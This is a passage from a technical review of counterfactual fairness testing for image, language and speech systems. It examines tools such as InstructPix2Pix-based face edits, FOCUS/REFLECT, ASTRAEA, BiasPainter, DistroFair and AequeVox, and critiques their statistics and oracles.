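InstructPix2Pix, the editor behind the CelebA-CF pairs, needs only a photograph and a written instruction, with no mask. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, trained it on artificial examples:

1. People wrote 700 examples, each with a caption, an instruction and the caption after the edit. The language model GPT-3 learned from these and produced more than 450,000 others.
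2. The image generator Stable Diffusion drew a picture for each caption. Two similar captions can give very different pictures, so the program reused the network's attention weights, which link words to parts of the picture, for some of the denoising steps. It drew 100 candidate pairs for each pair of captions and used CLIP to select good ones.
3. A network learned to predict the noise in a noisy copy of the edited picture, given the original picture I and the instruction T. In some training examples the program left out the picture, the instruction or both, so the network can also make predictions without them.

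To edit a photograph, the program starts from noise and combines three predictions at each step:

ẽ = e(∅, ∅) + s_I · [e(I, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s_T · [e(I, T) − e(I, ∅)].

∅ stands for a missing input. The first bracket is the difference the photograph makes to the prediction, and the second is the difference the instruction makes. The guidance scales s_I and s_T multiply these differences, so values above 1 exaggerate them. Suppose that for one number in the picture the three predictions are 0.2 with no inputs, 0.5 with the photograph, and 0.6 with both. With both scales at 1, the result is 0.6. For their gender edits, Jung and colleagues set s_I to 1.8 and s_T to 7.5, which gives 0.2 + 0.54 + 0.75 = 1.49, so the instruction contributes 0.75 instead of 0.1.

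According to *Focus on Your Instruction* (2023), raising s_I preserves more of the photograph but weakens the edit, and raising s_T risks changing too much. SDEdit, which Jung and colleagues used to edit hair length, has a similar trade-off controlled by a single setting, the amount of noise. It adds noise to the photograph and then removes it under a new prompt, and more noise allows a larger change.

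If an edit meant to make a woman look like a man is too weak, both images in the fairness test still look like women, and the tester wrongly counts an unchanged output as fair treatment. If the edit is too strong, it may also change the person's age or expression, causing false alarms. One setting may not suit everyone. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that editors made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and in most cases to older faces. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) reports that some editors also tend to lighten skin without being asked.

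### Wholly synthetic sets

Early diffusion-based tests often used no real photographs. For *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) wrote captions such as "a photo of an Asian female doctor" for 260 occupations and combinations of race, gender and physical characteristics. They generated each set of pictures together, sharing attention weights as Brooks and colleagues had done. They kept 170,832 of 5.4 million candidates. In a sample of the sets that varied race and gender, 97.5% of the images matched their captions.

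They tested six models that match pictures to text. Each model received a neutral query, such as "a construction worker", and ranked the pictures of that occupation. The measure was

MaxSkew = the largest value, over all groups, of log(share of the top K pictures / desired share).

With six races and two genders, K is 12 and each group should supply one picture. If four of the 12 pictures show White men, the skew for White men is log 4, or about 1.39. All six models returned skewed results, and the skew was greatest for combinations of race and gender. CLIP and FLAVA had the lowest skew overall. But Howard and colleagues had used CLIP to discard sets whose attributes the model could not recognise well, so the choice of test inputs depended partly on one of the models being tested.

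PAIRS (Kathleen Fraser and Svetlana Kiritchenko, 2024) is a smaller set that also contains parallel pictures varying in race and gender. Chen, Huang and colleagues object that such pictures may differ from real photographs and contain artefacts of the generator. They edited real photographs instead in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026).

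### FOCUS and REFLECT

The FOCUS image set starts from 48 photographs, eight for each of six occupations: chief executive, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro made ten versions of each, one for every combination of five races (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern) and two genders, for a total of 480 images. Only the name of the target group changed between prompts. Each prompt specified that the editor should change only the face and keep the clothes, body, pose, background, expression and approximate age. Hairstyle and accessories could change if the new face would otherwise look wrong.

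The editor was thus instructed to change only the face, with no mask to enforce this. To see how well it followed the instruction, Chen, Huang and colleagues compared images made from the same photograph. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it. They also asked the language model GPT-4o to name the race and gender in a subset of the images, and it gave the intended answer for both in 97.9% of cases. The edits are therefore recognisable to another model, but people did not check them.

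REFLECT is a set of three tasks that use these images to test vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input:

- **Pairwise comparison.** The model sees two versions of one photograph and chooses who seems to have a higher income, who seems more educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. The last question measures perceived safety. Ten versions form 45 pairs, so 48 photographs give 2,160 comparisons per question.
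- **Multiple choice.** The model sees one image and picks one of six salary brackets or one of four levels of education.
- **Salary recommendation.** The model acts as a hiring manager and recommends a salary from a portrait, an occupation and a short biography. Each of the 80 portraits for an occupation appears with each of 50 biographies, which gives 24,000 cases in all.

The systems tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and DeepSeek-VL2. All date from 2024 or 2025, and newer versions may behave differently. DeepSeek-VL2 mostly repeated the same multiple-choice answer, so the main results cover only the other four models. The results for recommended salaries cover only GPT-5, Gemini and Llama.

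### The preference that reverses

In the pairwise comparisons, the models tended to choose men as having higher incomes and women as safer to approach. For education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to choose men, while the other two models had weaker and more mixed preferences. Black women lost most of their income comparisons, and White men won most of theirs. When the researchers repeated the income question with some randomness in the answers, the gender win rate was 98.6%, where 50% would mean no preference.

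Chen, Huang and colleagues summarise the strength of all these preferences by the average distance of the win rates from 50% over the 45 pairs of groups. Adding 50 to that figure gives the average win rate of whichever group the model preferred, in percent:

| Model | Income | Education | Perceived safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4 | 92.3 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 89.1 | 68.0 | 76.0 |
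| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88.0 | 74.6 | 79.0 |

A model that chose at random would score a little under 60 rather than 50, because any two groups are compared in at most 48 photographs. The preferences about income are far stronger than chance would produce.

It is less clear what these results mean. The prompt for the pairwise comparisons instructed the model to predict the snap judgments people generally make from someone's looks, including stereotyped ones. A model that has learned the stereotypes and follows the instruction will choose men for income and women for safety, whether or not it treats people differently in other tasks. A forced choice also exaggerates small differences, since a model that rates one face as very slightly richer can choose it every time.

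In the other two tasks, the models were not asked for stereotypes, and the effects were weaker. In the multiple-choice task, the models placed men in higher salary brackets than women, and people of most other races in lower brackets than White people. For education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women and Qwen favoured men. But when the researchers allowed for the small number of photographs, the average gender gap differed reliably from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the race gap did so in four.

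Salary recommendations varied most for chief executives. Across all occupations, race had a statistically significant effect on Llama's recommendations (p < 0.001), but not on GPT-5's (p = 0.055) or Gemini's (p = 0.47). Gender had no significant effect on any of the three models' recommendations. For cooks, however, Gemini's recommendations varied significantly with both race and gender. For GPT-5, only one of 18 tests within single occupations reached p < 0.05, about as many as expected by chance.

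### Discarded answers

Chen, Huang and colleagues asked each pairwise question twice, with the images in opposite order, and kept the comparison only if the model chose the same person both times. They discarded 13.4% of comparisons for income, 9.4% for education and 35.0% for perceived safety, or 19.2% overall. Refusals to answer accounted for 87.3% of the discarded comparisons.

Discarding inconsistent answers is reasonable, but a refusal is itself an output. The share of comparisons kept was equal for men and women, but for perceived safety it differed between races by about 11 percentage points. If a model refuses more often when one of the people is Black, for example, it treats that pair differently, and a win rate calculated only from the remaining answers does not reflect this.

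### Checks on expression and on the editor

A smile could make someone seem safer to approach, so the researchers used a vision-language model to label each image as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1% of images, the expression differed from the most common one among the versions of the same photograph. The researchers removed those images and repeated the analysis of perceived safety. The new win rates ranked the groups in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.94) and differed from the old ones by 7 percentage points on average. Large changes of expression therefore don't explain the result. However, the three labels are too broad to rule out slightly warmer smiles on the women's faces.

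The choice of editor seems to matter more. Chen, Huang and colleagues edited 12 of the photographs again with OpenAI's GPT-5 Image and repeated the multiple-choice task with three models. For each model and question, they counted the occupations in which the gender gap had the same direction with both editors:

| Model | Salary | Education |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
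| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 50% | 100% |

Chance alone would give 50% agreement. The researchers also compared the editors by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of answers differ and is zero if they are the same. The divergences between editors ranged from 0.042 to 0.074, which the researchers call small. Even the lowest is much larger than the effect being measured, because the divergence between the genders in the main salary results is only about 0.005. With two photographs per occupation, chance may account for much of the disagreement between editors. The comparison is too small to show that the results would be the same with another editor.

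### A changed face above an unchanged body

A face-only edit is supposed to isolate the effect of the face, which is hardest for gender because bodies and clothes are often gendered too. If a photograph shows a male chief executive in a suit and tie, FOCUS includes versions with a woman's face on the same body and clothes. If a model predicts a lower salary for these versions, the cause may be the woman's face or the unusual combination. In a photograph of a woman, the man's face is the mismatched one, so a penalty for mismatches would lower the salary predicted for the man instead. The two effects cancel out only if the source photographs show equal numbers of men and women.

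Chen, Huang and colleagues examined this in the multiple-choice task by separating the 240 images in which the new face matched the gender of the original person from the 240 in which it did not. The gaps between men and women were as follows, with positive values favouring men:

| Question | All images | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.129 | 0.112 | 0.148 |
| Education | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.121 |

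They conclude that mismatches are not the main cause, because the gap persists without them. That much is correct, but the matched images lack the control that FOCUS was built to provide. The men's faces all come from photographs of men and the women's from photographs of women, so clothes, posture and background also differ.

Combining the two halves gives a better test. Let F be the effect of a man's face and B the effect of everything else in a photograph of a man, both relative to a woman. The matched gap is then F + B. The mismatched images put men's faces in photographs of women and women's faces in photographs of men, so their gap is F − B. For salary, F + B = 0.112 and F − B = 0.148, which gives F = 0.130 and B = −0.018. Nearly all of the gap comes from the face if both kinds of mismatch affect the answers equally. If a woman's face above a man's suit lowers the salary more than a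 man's face above a woman's blouse does, part of the mismatched gap has another cause, and these two figures aren't enough to separate it from the effect of the face.

The pairwise comparisons are more vulnerable to this problem, because every pair of a man and a woman from the same photograph contains exactly one mismatch. The researchers did not repeat the check for these comparisons. The reversal between questions is somewhat reassuring, since a general tendency to judge mismatched pictures less favorably would probably push the answers about income and safety in the same direction. The researchers also have no equivalent check for race, although an edited picture may combine a new face with hands or forearms of the original skin tone.

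### People added to real places

Even a perfect face-only edit does not test how a model reacts to the rest of a person's appearance. *GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) measured how large that reaction can be in models that estimate where a photograph was taken. The oracle is unusually clear in this task because adding a person to a photograph does not change where it was taken.

One study used a diffusion editor to add a person to the foreground of 329 real scenes, 47 from each of seven parts of the world. Each scene has 28 edited versions, covering seven races, two genders, and clothing that the prompt either left unspecified or associated with the person's race. For GeoCLIP, a model built to estimate where a photo was taken, the share of estimates within 2,500 kilometres of the true location fell from 81.9% to 55.3%.

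A person also hides part of the scene, and the editor may alter the background. To separate these causes, Niccoli and colleagues blacked out the person in each edited picture and the same area in the original. Accuracy was 73.4% on the masked originals and 72.7% on the masked edits. They then blurred the faces in the unmasked edits. This allowed them to divide the total drop of 26.6 percentage points approximately:

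| Cause | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hidden scenery | 8.5 |
| Changes to the background | 0.7 |
| The person's face | 8.4 |
| The rest of the person, including clothes | 9.0 |

Dressing Black people in clothes associated with their race lowered accuracy by a further 15.5 points, while the same change for Middle Eastern people raised it by 0.4 points. A test that changed only faces would have missed these effects of clothing.

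Blurring the faces raised accuracy by 7.9 to 11.7 points for six of the groups but by only 1.7 points for White people, so GeoCLIP seems to be misled mainly by the faces of people who are not White. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show unequal treatment, because people of every race can distract a model.

Niccoli and colleagues also looked at scenes first placed outside the region they associated with the added person's race, and counted how often adding the person moved the estimate into that region. This happened in more than 28% of cases for the three specialised models and in 16% to 24% for four general vision-language models. Some of these moves would occur whoever was added, so a stricter measure would subtract the rate at which adding people of other races moves the estimate to the same region.

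## Grammars that generate test inputs

Testers can change one word in a sentence generated by a grammar and know that the others are the same, whereas when they edit a photograph, they find out only afterwards what else has changed. *ASTRAEA* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2022) presents a fairness-testing tool that uses grammars in this way, but it tests only systems that process text. In a test of images or speech, the program that converts the sentences into pictures or audio can reintroduce unintended changes.

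### The protected slot

The grammar below is a shortened version of one of ASTRAEA's. It tests coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person.

- TEXT → "The" JOB "was" ACTION. PRONOUN "told the" LISTENER "that" NEWS.
- JOB → "farmer" | "pilot" | "nurse" | "CEO"
- ACTION → "passing by" | "sitting"
- PRONOUN → "He" | "She"
- LISTENER → "baker" | "designer"
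- NEWS → "the document was signed" | "the train was late"

PRONOUN is the protected slot. A counterfactual pair comes out of the grammar as follows:

1. Start from TEXT and apply its only rule: The JOB was ACTION. PRONOUN told the LISTENER that NEWS.
2. Replace each remaining symbol with a randomly chosen alternative: The farmer was passing by. He told the baker that the document was signed.
3. Go back to the protected slot and choose the other alternative: The farmer was passing by. She told the baker that the document was signed.

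The grammar yields 64 texts, or 32 such pairs. The oracle is a metamorphic relation under which the system should link the pronoun to the same person in both texts. AllenNLP, one of the systems tested, linked "He" to the farmer. In the version with "She", it left the pronoun out and linked the farmer to the baker.

### From random to weighted choices

ASTRAEA works in two phases. In the first, every alternative in a rule is equally likely, and the program counts how often each word appears in a test and how often that test reveals a violation. Dividing the second count by the first gives the word's error rate e. In the second phase, the program chooses word i from a rule with probability

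p_i = e_i / Σ e_j,

where the sum runs over all the words in that rule. The program also looks for words with unusual error rates. It takes the median rate m, finds how far each word's rate is from m, and takes the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation. A word's anomaly index is then

(e_i − m) / median absolute deviation.

Suppose the first phase tests each job in the grammar above with 100 pairs:

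| Job | Violations | New probability | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 5 | 6.25% | −1.25 |
| Pilot | 10 | 12.5% | −0.75 |
| Nurse | 25 | 31.25% | 0.75 |
| CEO | 40 | 50% | 2.25 |

The overall violation rate in the first phase is 20%. With the new probabilities it rises to about 29%, although the system under test hasn't changed. The second phase is good at finding failures, but its violation rate doesn't estimate how often the system fails.

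ASTRAEA reports any word whose index is above 2 or below −2, so it would report "CEO" in this example. It also reported "CEO" when testing a real system, NeuralCoref, which linked "CEO" to "He" but not to "She" in 98% of the tests containing that word. The index for "CEO" was 6.5, and the indices for all other jobs were between −2 and 2.

Soremekun and colleagues write that an index above 2 marks an outlier with more than 95% confidence if the rates follow a normal distribution. This holds only if the deviation is first multiplied by about 1.48. With their printed formula, about 18% of normally distributed values would have an index above 2. An index of 6.5 is convincing evidence of an outlier either way, but an index of 2.25 is weak evidence.

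### Results on 18 language systems

The 2022 evaluation covered three coreference systems, four language models that fill in a missing word, and 11 sentiment analysers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. The tests swapped pronouns, names, religions or occupations. For example, Google's sentiment service scored "The CEO feels enraged" at −0.7 and "The cleaner feels enraged" at +0.6.

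| Phase | Test cases | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 301,069 | 40,308 | 13.4% |
| Weighted | 272,131 | 62,228 | 22.9% |
| Both | 573,200 | 102,536 | 17.9% |

The combined rate of about 18% depends on the testers' choices, including the share of weighted tests and the threshold for the word-filling models. For these models, a case was a violation if the probability of "his" or "her" differed between two occupations by more than the threshold. Soremekun and colleagues used six thresholds and added up the results. The share of cases that were violations ranged from 56% at the strictest threshold, 0.05, to 12% at the loosest, 0.3.

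The violations do not seem to result from nonsensical sentences. When 205 people rated how sensible sentences were on a scale from 1 to 10, they gave ASTRAEA's sentences an average of 6.3 and human-written ones 7.8. Sentences that had revealed violations scored slightly higher (6.5) than those that had not (6.1), though the study included only ten of each.

The diagnosis also helped to repair a sentiment classifier. Soremekun and colleagues generated more sentences containing the words that caused the most violations and added these sentences to the training data. The grammar determined each sentence's correct label. For example, a sentence containing "excited" is positive. Additions equal to 1% of the training data cut violations by 43%, and additions of 5% cut them by 93%. The average reduction was 76%, and accuracy fell from 87% to 85.6%. These violations were measured on sentences generated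 by the same grammar, so the classifier may partly have learned the grammar's sentence patterns. When the researchers put the problem words into differently built sentences from the hand-written Winogender collection, violations fell by 51%.

A grammar can reveal only the biases that its words can express. Soremekun and colleagues left non-binary gender out of the main experiments because the coreference systems gave no output for over 90% of sentences with a singular "they". This lack of output is arguably a fairness failure in itself. *GenFair* (2025), which presents a rival tool, found that an ASTRAEA-style grammar produced the least varied sentences of the methods compared, and attributed this to the grammar's rigid sentence structures.

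### Sentences as prompts and scripts

Soremekun and colleagues cite grammars for images, but these describe the PNG and JPEG file formats. Such a grammar specifies the order of the data in a file and has no symbol for a person's gender. The researchers note that no one had yet explored how grammar symbols relate to sensitive attributes in images.

A more practical approach is to generate a description from a grammar and have an image generator draw it. "A woman is repairing a car outdoors" and "a man is repairing a car outdoors" then become two pictures for the system under test. The captions for SocialCounterfactuals, with their slots for race, gender and occupation, were a simple version of this. In speech tests, the protected attribute can move from the words to the voice:

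- RECORDING → VOICE SCRIPT
- VOICE → "older woman, Scottish accent" | "older woman, Indian accent"

A speech synthesiser reads the same script in each voice, and the script serves as the correct transcript. *Position* (2026), which proposes standards for evaluating the fairness of generative models, likewise recommends that audio tests use the same content with different speaker identities.

Fairness tests that apply an explicit grammar with nested rules to images or audio appear to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026. Researchers mostly use templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for single words or phrases, and they often test the image or audio generator itself. *ContextBias* (2026) fills slots for a role, a location and an activity to make 1,656 prompts for image generators, some with settings that suit the role and some with unrelated ones. *TTA-Bench* (2025) tests models that generate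 sounds from text, using 50 prompts in a male and a female version that differ only in words such as "man" and "woman".

### BiasPainter

*New Job, New Gender?* (Wang, Wan et al., 2024) presents BiasPainter, a tool that reverses ASTRAEA's method. The slot in the prompt holds a neutral word, such as a profession, and a photograph shows the person's protected attributes. The image generator under test has to edit the photograph to fit the prompt. The oracle is that the person's gender, race and age should not change significantly.

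The 54 seed photographs show three people for each combination of three races, two genders and three age groups. The 228 prompts come from four templates, such as "a person who is a/an [word]", filled with 62 professions, 57 objects, 70 personality traits and 39 activities. Ten people rated the words beforehand, and the researchers dropped any words that seemed related to race, gender or age. Each of the six models tested, including Midjourney and three versions of Stable Diffusion, edited every photograph with every prompt, producing 12,312 images per model.

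Each edited image gets three scores:

- **Gender:** +1 if a man became a woman, −1 if a woman became a man, and 0 otherwise.
- **Age:** (new age − old age) / 25, with ages estimated by a commercial face-analysis service.
- **Race:** (new brightness − old brightness) / 20, where brightness is the average grey level of the facial skin.

The average over all photographs is the word's score. The average size of the word scores, ignoring their signs, is the model's score. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers five of the models, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) list the professions with the strongest effects on gender:

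| Model | Towards women | Towards men |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Nurse, receptionist, secretary (all 1.0) | Soldier (−1.0), pilot (−0.78) |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Nurse (0.89), receptionist (0.78) | Electrician, CEO (both −1.0) |
| Midjourney | Nurse (0.78), librarian (0.67) | Pilot (−1.0), president (−0.89) |
| InstructPix2Pix | Estate agent (1.0), nurse (0.67) | Fisherman (−0.78), engineer (−0.67) |

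The pattern is plausible and similar across models, but the figures do not fit the formula. Half of the 54 photographs show women, so the score could not exceed 27/54, or 0.5, even if every man became a woman. The published gender scores are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that the researchers divided by nine and used far fewer photographs for each word. A score of 0.33 would then mean a net change of three people.

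The race score has a more basic problem, because it responds to lighting as well as skin. InstructPix2Pix darkened faces most for "bartender", with a score of −2.18. That is a drop of about 44 grey levels, more than the average difference of 30 between the Black and White people in the seed photographs. The editor may have changed the person's race or placed them in a dim bar.

Wang and colleagues report that two annotators agreed with the tool on 90.8% of 120 image pairs. But the pairs for age and race showed either a large change or almost none, so the check left out the harder cases in between. For race, the annotators judged only whether the skin looked lighter or darker.

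The word scores also lack a baseline. If an editor makes everyone look younger whatever the prompt, every word gets a negative age score. Subtracting the score for a plain prompt such as "a person" would isolate the effect of the word. The models' overall scores may also differ partly because some models edit more strongly than others. InstructPix2Pix, which was designed to preserve the original photograph, had the lowest score, 0.42. The three versions of Stable Diffusion scored about 0.65, and two of them ran with a noise setting of 0.75 out of 1, which allows them to redraw much of the face.

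### DistroFair

A grammar divides a sentence into parts that a program can replace, and a program can treat a street scene the same way. DistroFair, which Rajan, Soremekun and colleagues (2023) describe in *Distribution-aware Fairness Test Generation*, inserts, deletes and rotates objects in photographs. It tests whether a recognition service detects some groups less reliably than others, where the groups are classes of objects, such as cars and traffic lights, rather than groups of people.

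The program works in four steps:

1. Sort the photographs into clusters with similar objects.
2. For each cluster, record the smallest and largest number of each object that the service detects, and the angles at which they appear.
3. Change a photograph so that it falls outside those ranges. For example, add more people than any photograph in the cluster contains, delete every car, or rotate a truck.
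4. Check whether the service still detects the other objects as before.

If the correct number of objects in class c is known, the error is

Err_c = |detected after − correct| − |detected before − correct|.

In one street scene with 15 cars, Microsoft's service detected three and missed 12. After DistroFair inserted two cats, the service detected two cars and missed 13, so the error is 13 − 12 = 1. If the correct number is unknown, a metamorphic oracle counts any change in the number detected, so it can count an improvement as an error. When DistroFair deleted the people from another scene, Amazon's service went from detecting two of the three traffic lights to detecting all three, and the metamorphic oracle recorded an error.

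Rajan and colleagues applied the tool to 615 photographs and tested services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They found violations in 21% of the 56,544 generated images, affecting 32% of the object classes, when they used correct counts as the oracle. A class is affected if its error rate exceeds the average over all classes. Unless all the rates are equal, at least one class must be above average, so some violations are almost certain even when the differences are trivial. The rates for individual services are more informative. Microsoft's service had violations in 39% of the images, Google's in 13% and Amazon's in 8%.

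To check realism, the researchers asked people to rate 30 original and 30 altered images from 0 to 10. Of the 105 participants, 81 passed a test in which they had to count vehicles. Their average ratings were:

| Images | Realism | Share of the original rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.89 | – |
| Objects deleted | 7.21 | 91% |
| Objects rotated | 6.57 | 83% |
| Objects inserted | 5.26 | 67% |
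| All altered images | 6.35 | 80% |

The headline figure of 80% gives the three operations equal weight, but insertion produced 73% of the images in the main experiment. Weighting the ratings by each operation's share of the images gives about 72%. An automatic quality score based on CLIP averaged 0.695 for the original images and 0.696 for the altered ones, so testers who relied on it would have missed a flaw that people noticed easily.

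Insertions cause false alarms more often for some classes than for others. The program places people and animals on the ground, in front of whatever is there, so it is more likely to hide a parked bicycle than a traffic light. The correct count still includes the hidden bicycle, so the test records an error when the service fails to detect it. Rajan and colleagues argue that artefacts should affect all classes about equally, so differences between classes would still be meaningful, but that is doubtful for insertions.

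A tester could use this method to test fairness between people by inserting pedestrians who differ in skin tone, one at a time, at the same spot and in the same pose. Each pedestrian would hide the same part of the scene, so the comparison would avoid this problem.

### What the words guarantee

A grammar lets the tester control coverage, because they can list every word in it, check which ones the tests have used, and generate tests for the rest. Combinations of words are much harder to cover. ASTRAEA's random phase used 98.9% of the words in its grammars but only 22.5% of the pairs of sensitive words. If a system fails only when two particular words occur together, random generation can easily miss the failure.

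The grammar also gives exact labels and makes failures traceable. In a text, the program inserts the pronoun, so its label is certain. If the output changes when "He" becomes "She", the pronoun is the only change in the input that could have caused it.

Neither guarantee holds once a sentence is turned into a picture or a recording. An image generator may draw a man when the prompt specifies a woman, so *INFELM* (2025), a framework for testing image generators, measures how often the people in the pictures match the prompt. A pair is valid only if both halves are right, so pairs are wrong more often than single pictures. If 91% of a generator's pictures showed the intended race, roughly as in Lui and colleagues' set, and the errors were independent, only about 83% of pairs would have both pictures right.

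Even when both generated images show the person described, changing one word of the prompt can change the whole image. An image of a woman repairing a car may have a different car, different clothes and a brighter background than its paired image. The changed word still caused these differences, but the system being tested may be reacting to the car rather than the person. Similarly, a synthetic voice can mispronounce a word in one accent but not in another, and testers can't detect this from the script.

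ASTRAEA's second phase could make this worse. Suppose an image generator draws nurses well but often distorts pilots' faces. The system under test fails on the distorted pictures, the error rate for "pilot" rises, and ASTRAEA generates more pilots, so it ends up searching for the generator's defects instead of the system's. To prevent this, the tester has to check the pictures or recordings before calculating the error rates and leave out those that do not match their sentences.

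## Transforming the signal directly

A signal transformation can change either the recording conditions or a cue to the protected attribute. When it disturbs everyone's recordings equally, the oracle is parity of robustness, meaning that accuracy should fall by the same amount for each group. When it changes the cue, for instance by raising the pitch of a man's voice, the output should stay the same.

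### How AequeVox works

AequeVox tests for parity of robustness. Rajan, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2021), in *AequeVox*, used recordings of real people because they doubt that synthetic speech captures how different groups talk. The tool needs no reference transcripts. It compares a base group B with another group K as follows:

1. Two recognisers transcribe each original recording, and the program measures how much their transcripts differ.
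2. The program transforms all the recordings and measures the difference again.
3. For each group, it subtracts the average from step 1 from the average in step 2. The results, D_B and D_K, show how much the transformation increased disagreement.
4. It reports a violation against B if D_B − D_K > τ, where τ is a threshold set by the user.

Each group is used in turn as the base group. The distance between two transcripts is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one into the other, divided by the number of words in the longer transcript. "Close the back door" and "close a black door" differ in two words out of four, so the distance is 0.5.

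Disagreement is only a rough substitute for error. If both recognisers make the same mistake, the distance is zero, and the tool treats the transcript as correct. A violation also doesn't show which recogniser made the mistake.

The eight transformations imitate conditions such as a noisy street, an overloaded microphone or a poor phone connection:

| Name | Effect on the waveform | Settings, mild to severe |
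|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds a random value to every sample | Signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to 2 |
| Amplitude | Multiplies every sample by a constant | 0.5 to 0.1, and also 2 |
| Clipping | Cuts off all peaks above a limit, then rescales | Limit from 5% to 1% of the maximum |
| Drop | Silences random pieces 20 milliseconds long | 5% to 25% of the pieces |
| Frame | Silences a random 10% of the pieces | Pieces 10 to 50 milliseconds long |
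| Low-pass filter | Weakens frequencies above a cut-off | 900 to 500 hertz |
| High-pass filter | Weakens frequencies below a cut-off | 500 to 900 hertz |
| Scale | Slows the recording down | 0.9 to 0.5 of the original speed |

### Which groups lost more

The systems under test were the commercial recognisers of Google, Microsoft and IBM, which Rajan and colleagues compared in pairs. The recordings came from four public collections:

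| Collection | Speakers | Violations against each group |
|---|---|---|
| Speech Accent Archive | 28, with seven first languages | Indonesian 311, English 312, Gujarati 406, French 413, Ganda 844, Russian 853, Korean 1,086 |
| RAVDESS (emotional speech) | 8 | Men 28, women 176 |
| British Midlands and Nigerian English | 4 from each | Midlands 93, Nigerian 239 |

Rajan and colleagues summarise this as 109% more errors for non-native speakers than for native ones, 528.5% more for women than for men, and 156.9% more for Nigerian speakers than for those from the Midlands. An error here is a violation reported by the tool, not a misrecognised word, so the second figure does not mean that the recognisers got six times as many words wrong for women.

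The totals also add up the results for four thresholds, so one large difference can count four times. At the strictest threshold, 0.01, there were 92 violations against women and 12 against men. At the loosest, 0.15, there were 10 and 3. The finding about native speakers depends even more on the threshold. At 0.15 there were 26 violations against English speakers, more than against French (8), Indonesian (14) or Gujarati (24) speakers.

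Slowing a recording produced 18 of the 28 violations against men, but only 2 of those against women. Rajan and colleagues call the two groups' results for this transformation comparable, which doesn't fit these figures. The difference may arise because slowing a recording also lowers its pitch. At 0.7 of the original speed, a voice at 250 hertz drops to 175, which is normal for a man, while one at 120 drops to 84, which is unusually low for anyone. If pitch explains the difference, this transformation changes a cue to gender as well as the listening conditions.

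Each of these groups has only about four speakers. By the formula Herron and colleagues use to arrive at 35 speakers per group, groups of four can reveal only differences in word error rate of about 0.30 or more, which is twice AequeVox's loosest threshold. A test of how much each speaker's results worsen may need fewer speakers, because some of the variation between speakers cancels out. Even so, the results are better evidence about these particular speakers than about women or Nigerians in general.

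### How the verdict depends on the rule

Suppose noise raises the error rate from 10% to 18% for group A and from 12% to 30% for group B. The rises are 8 and 18 percentage points, a difference of 10 points. AequeVox would report a violation against B at a threshold of 0.01 or 0.05, but not at 0.10 or 0.15, because the difference must exceed the threshold. The tester should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the results, and Chen and colleagues define a group-fairness bug by a predetermined threshold.

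The starting error rates matter too. In the table below, group A's error rate always rises from 10% to 18%, a relative increase of 80%. The last column gives the measure Herron and colleagues recommend, the relative word-error-rate gap, calculated for groups of equal size.

| Group B's error rate | B's rise minus A's | B's relative rise | Gap before and after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% to 30% | 10 points | 150% | 18 and 50 |
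| 24% to 42% | 10 points | 75% | 82 and 80 |
| 40% to 45% | −3 points | 12.5% | 120 and 86 |

In the first row, B fares worse by every measure. In the second, the absolute difference is the same, but the relative gap narrows slightly because B's errors grow by a smaller proportion than A's. In the third, the recogniser gets 45% of B's words wrong and only 18% of A's, yet AequeVox would report a violation against A at the strictest threshold because B had less room to get worse. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that their method requires recognisers that start with good accuracy.

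Lin and colleagues give two criteria for fairness under disturbance. One limits the gap between groups in the disturbed recordings, and the other limits the difference between the groups' losses. In the third row, the gap is 27 points and the difference in losses is 3 points in the opposite direction, so a tester who reports only the difference in losses would miss most of the unfairness.

### Could people still understand the recordings?

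A recogniser should not be marked down for missing words that nobody could make out, so Rajan and colleagues asked 200 people, recruited online, to rate transformed versions of one recording from 1 (not comprehensible at all) to 10 (just as comprehensible as the original). The average rating was above 7 for 82.9% of the settings. The lowest average was 6.78, for speech at half speed.

These ratings are limited evidence that people could understand the distorted speech. Participants could compare each distorted version with the original recording, so they may already have known the words. They also seem to have used the scale loosely. Halving the volume, which should barely affect comprehension, scored only 7.63, and the mildest and harshest settings differed by only about half a point on average. The recognisers, by contrast, had an average word error rate of 89% on the two slowest settings,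 which Rajan and colleagues excluded from the fairness results. A better test would ask people who had not heard the original to write down the words.

The recording also had only one speaker, a woman whose native language is English. Rajan and colleagues assume that a transformation affects comprehension equally for every voice, but this is close to what a fairness test needs to establish. If people also miss more words from Korean speakers than from English ones in noise, a recogniser that does the same may be responding to a real loss of information.

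When Rajan and colleagues kept only settings rated at least 7.2, violations against women fell from 176 to 88 but still outnumbered those against men, which stayed at 28. English speakers had 246 violations, more than French (240), Indonesian (225) and Gujarati (166) speakers, so the simple contrast between native and non-native speakers disappeared.

### Finding fragile words

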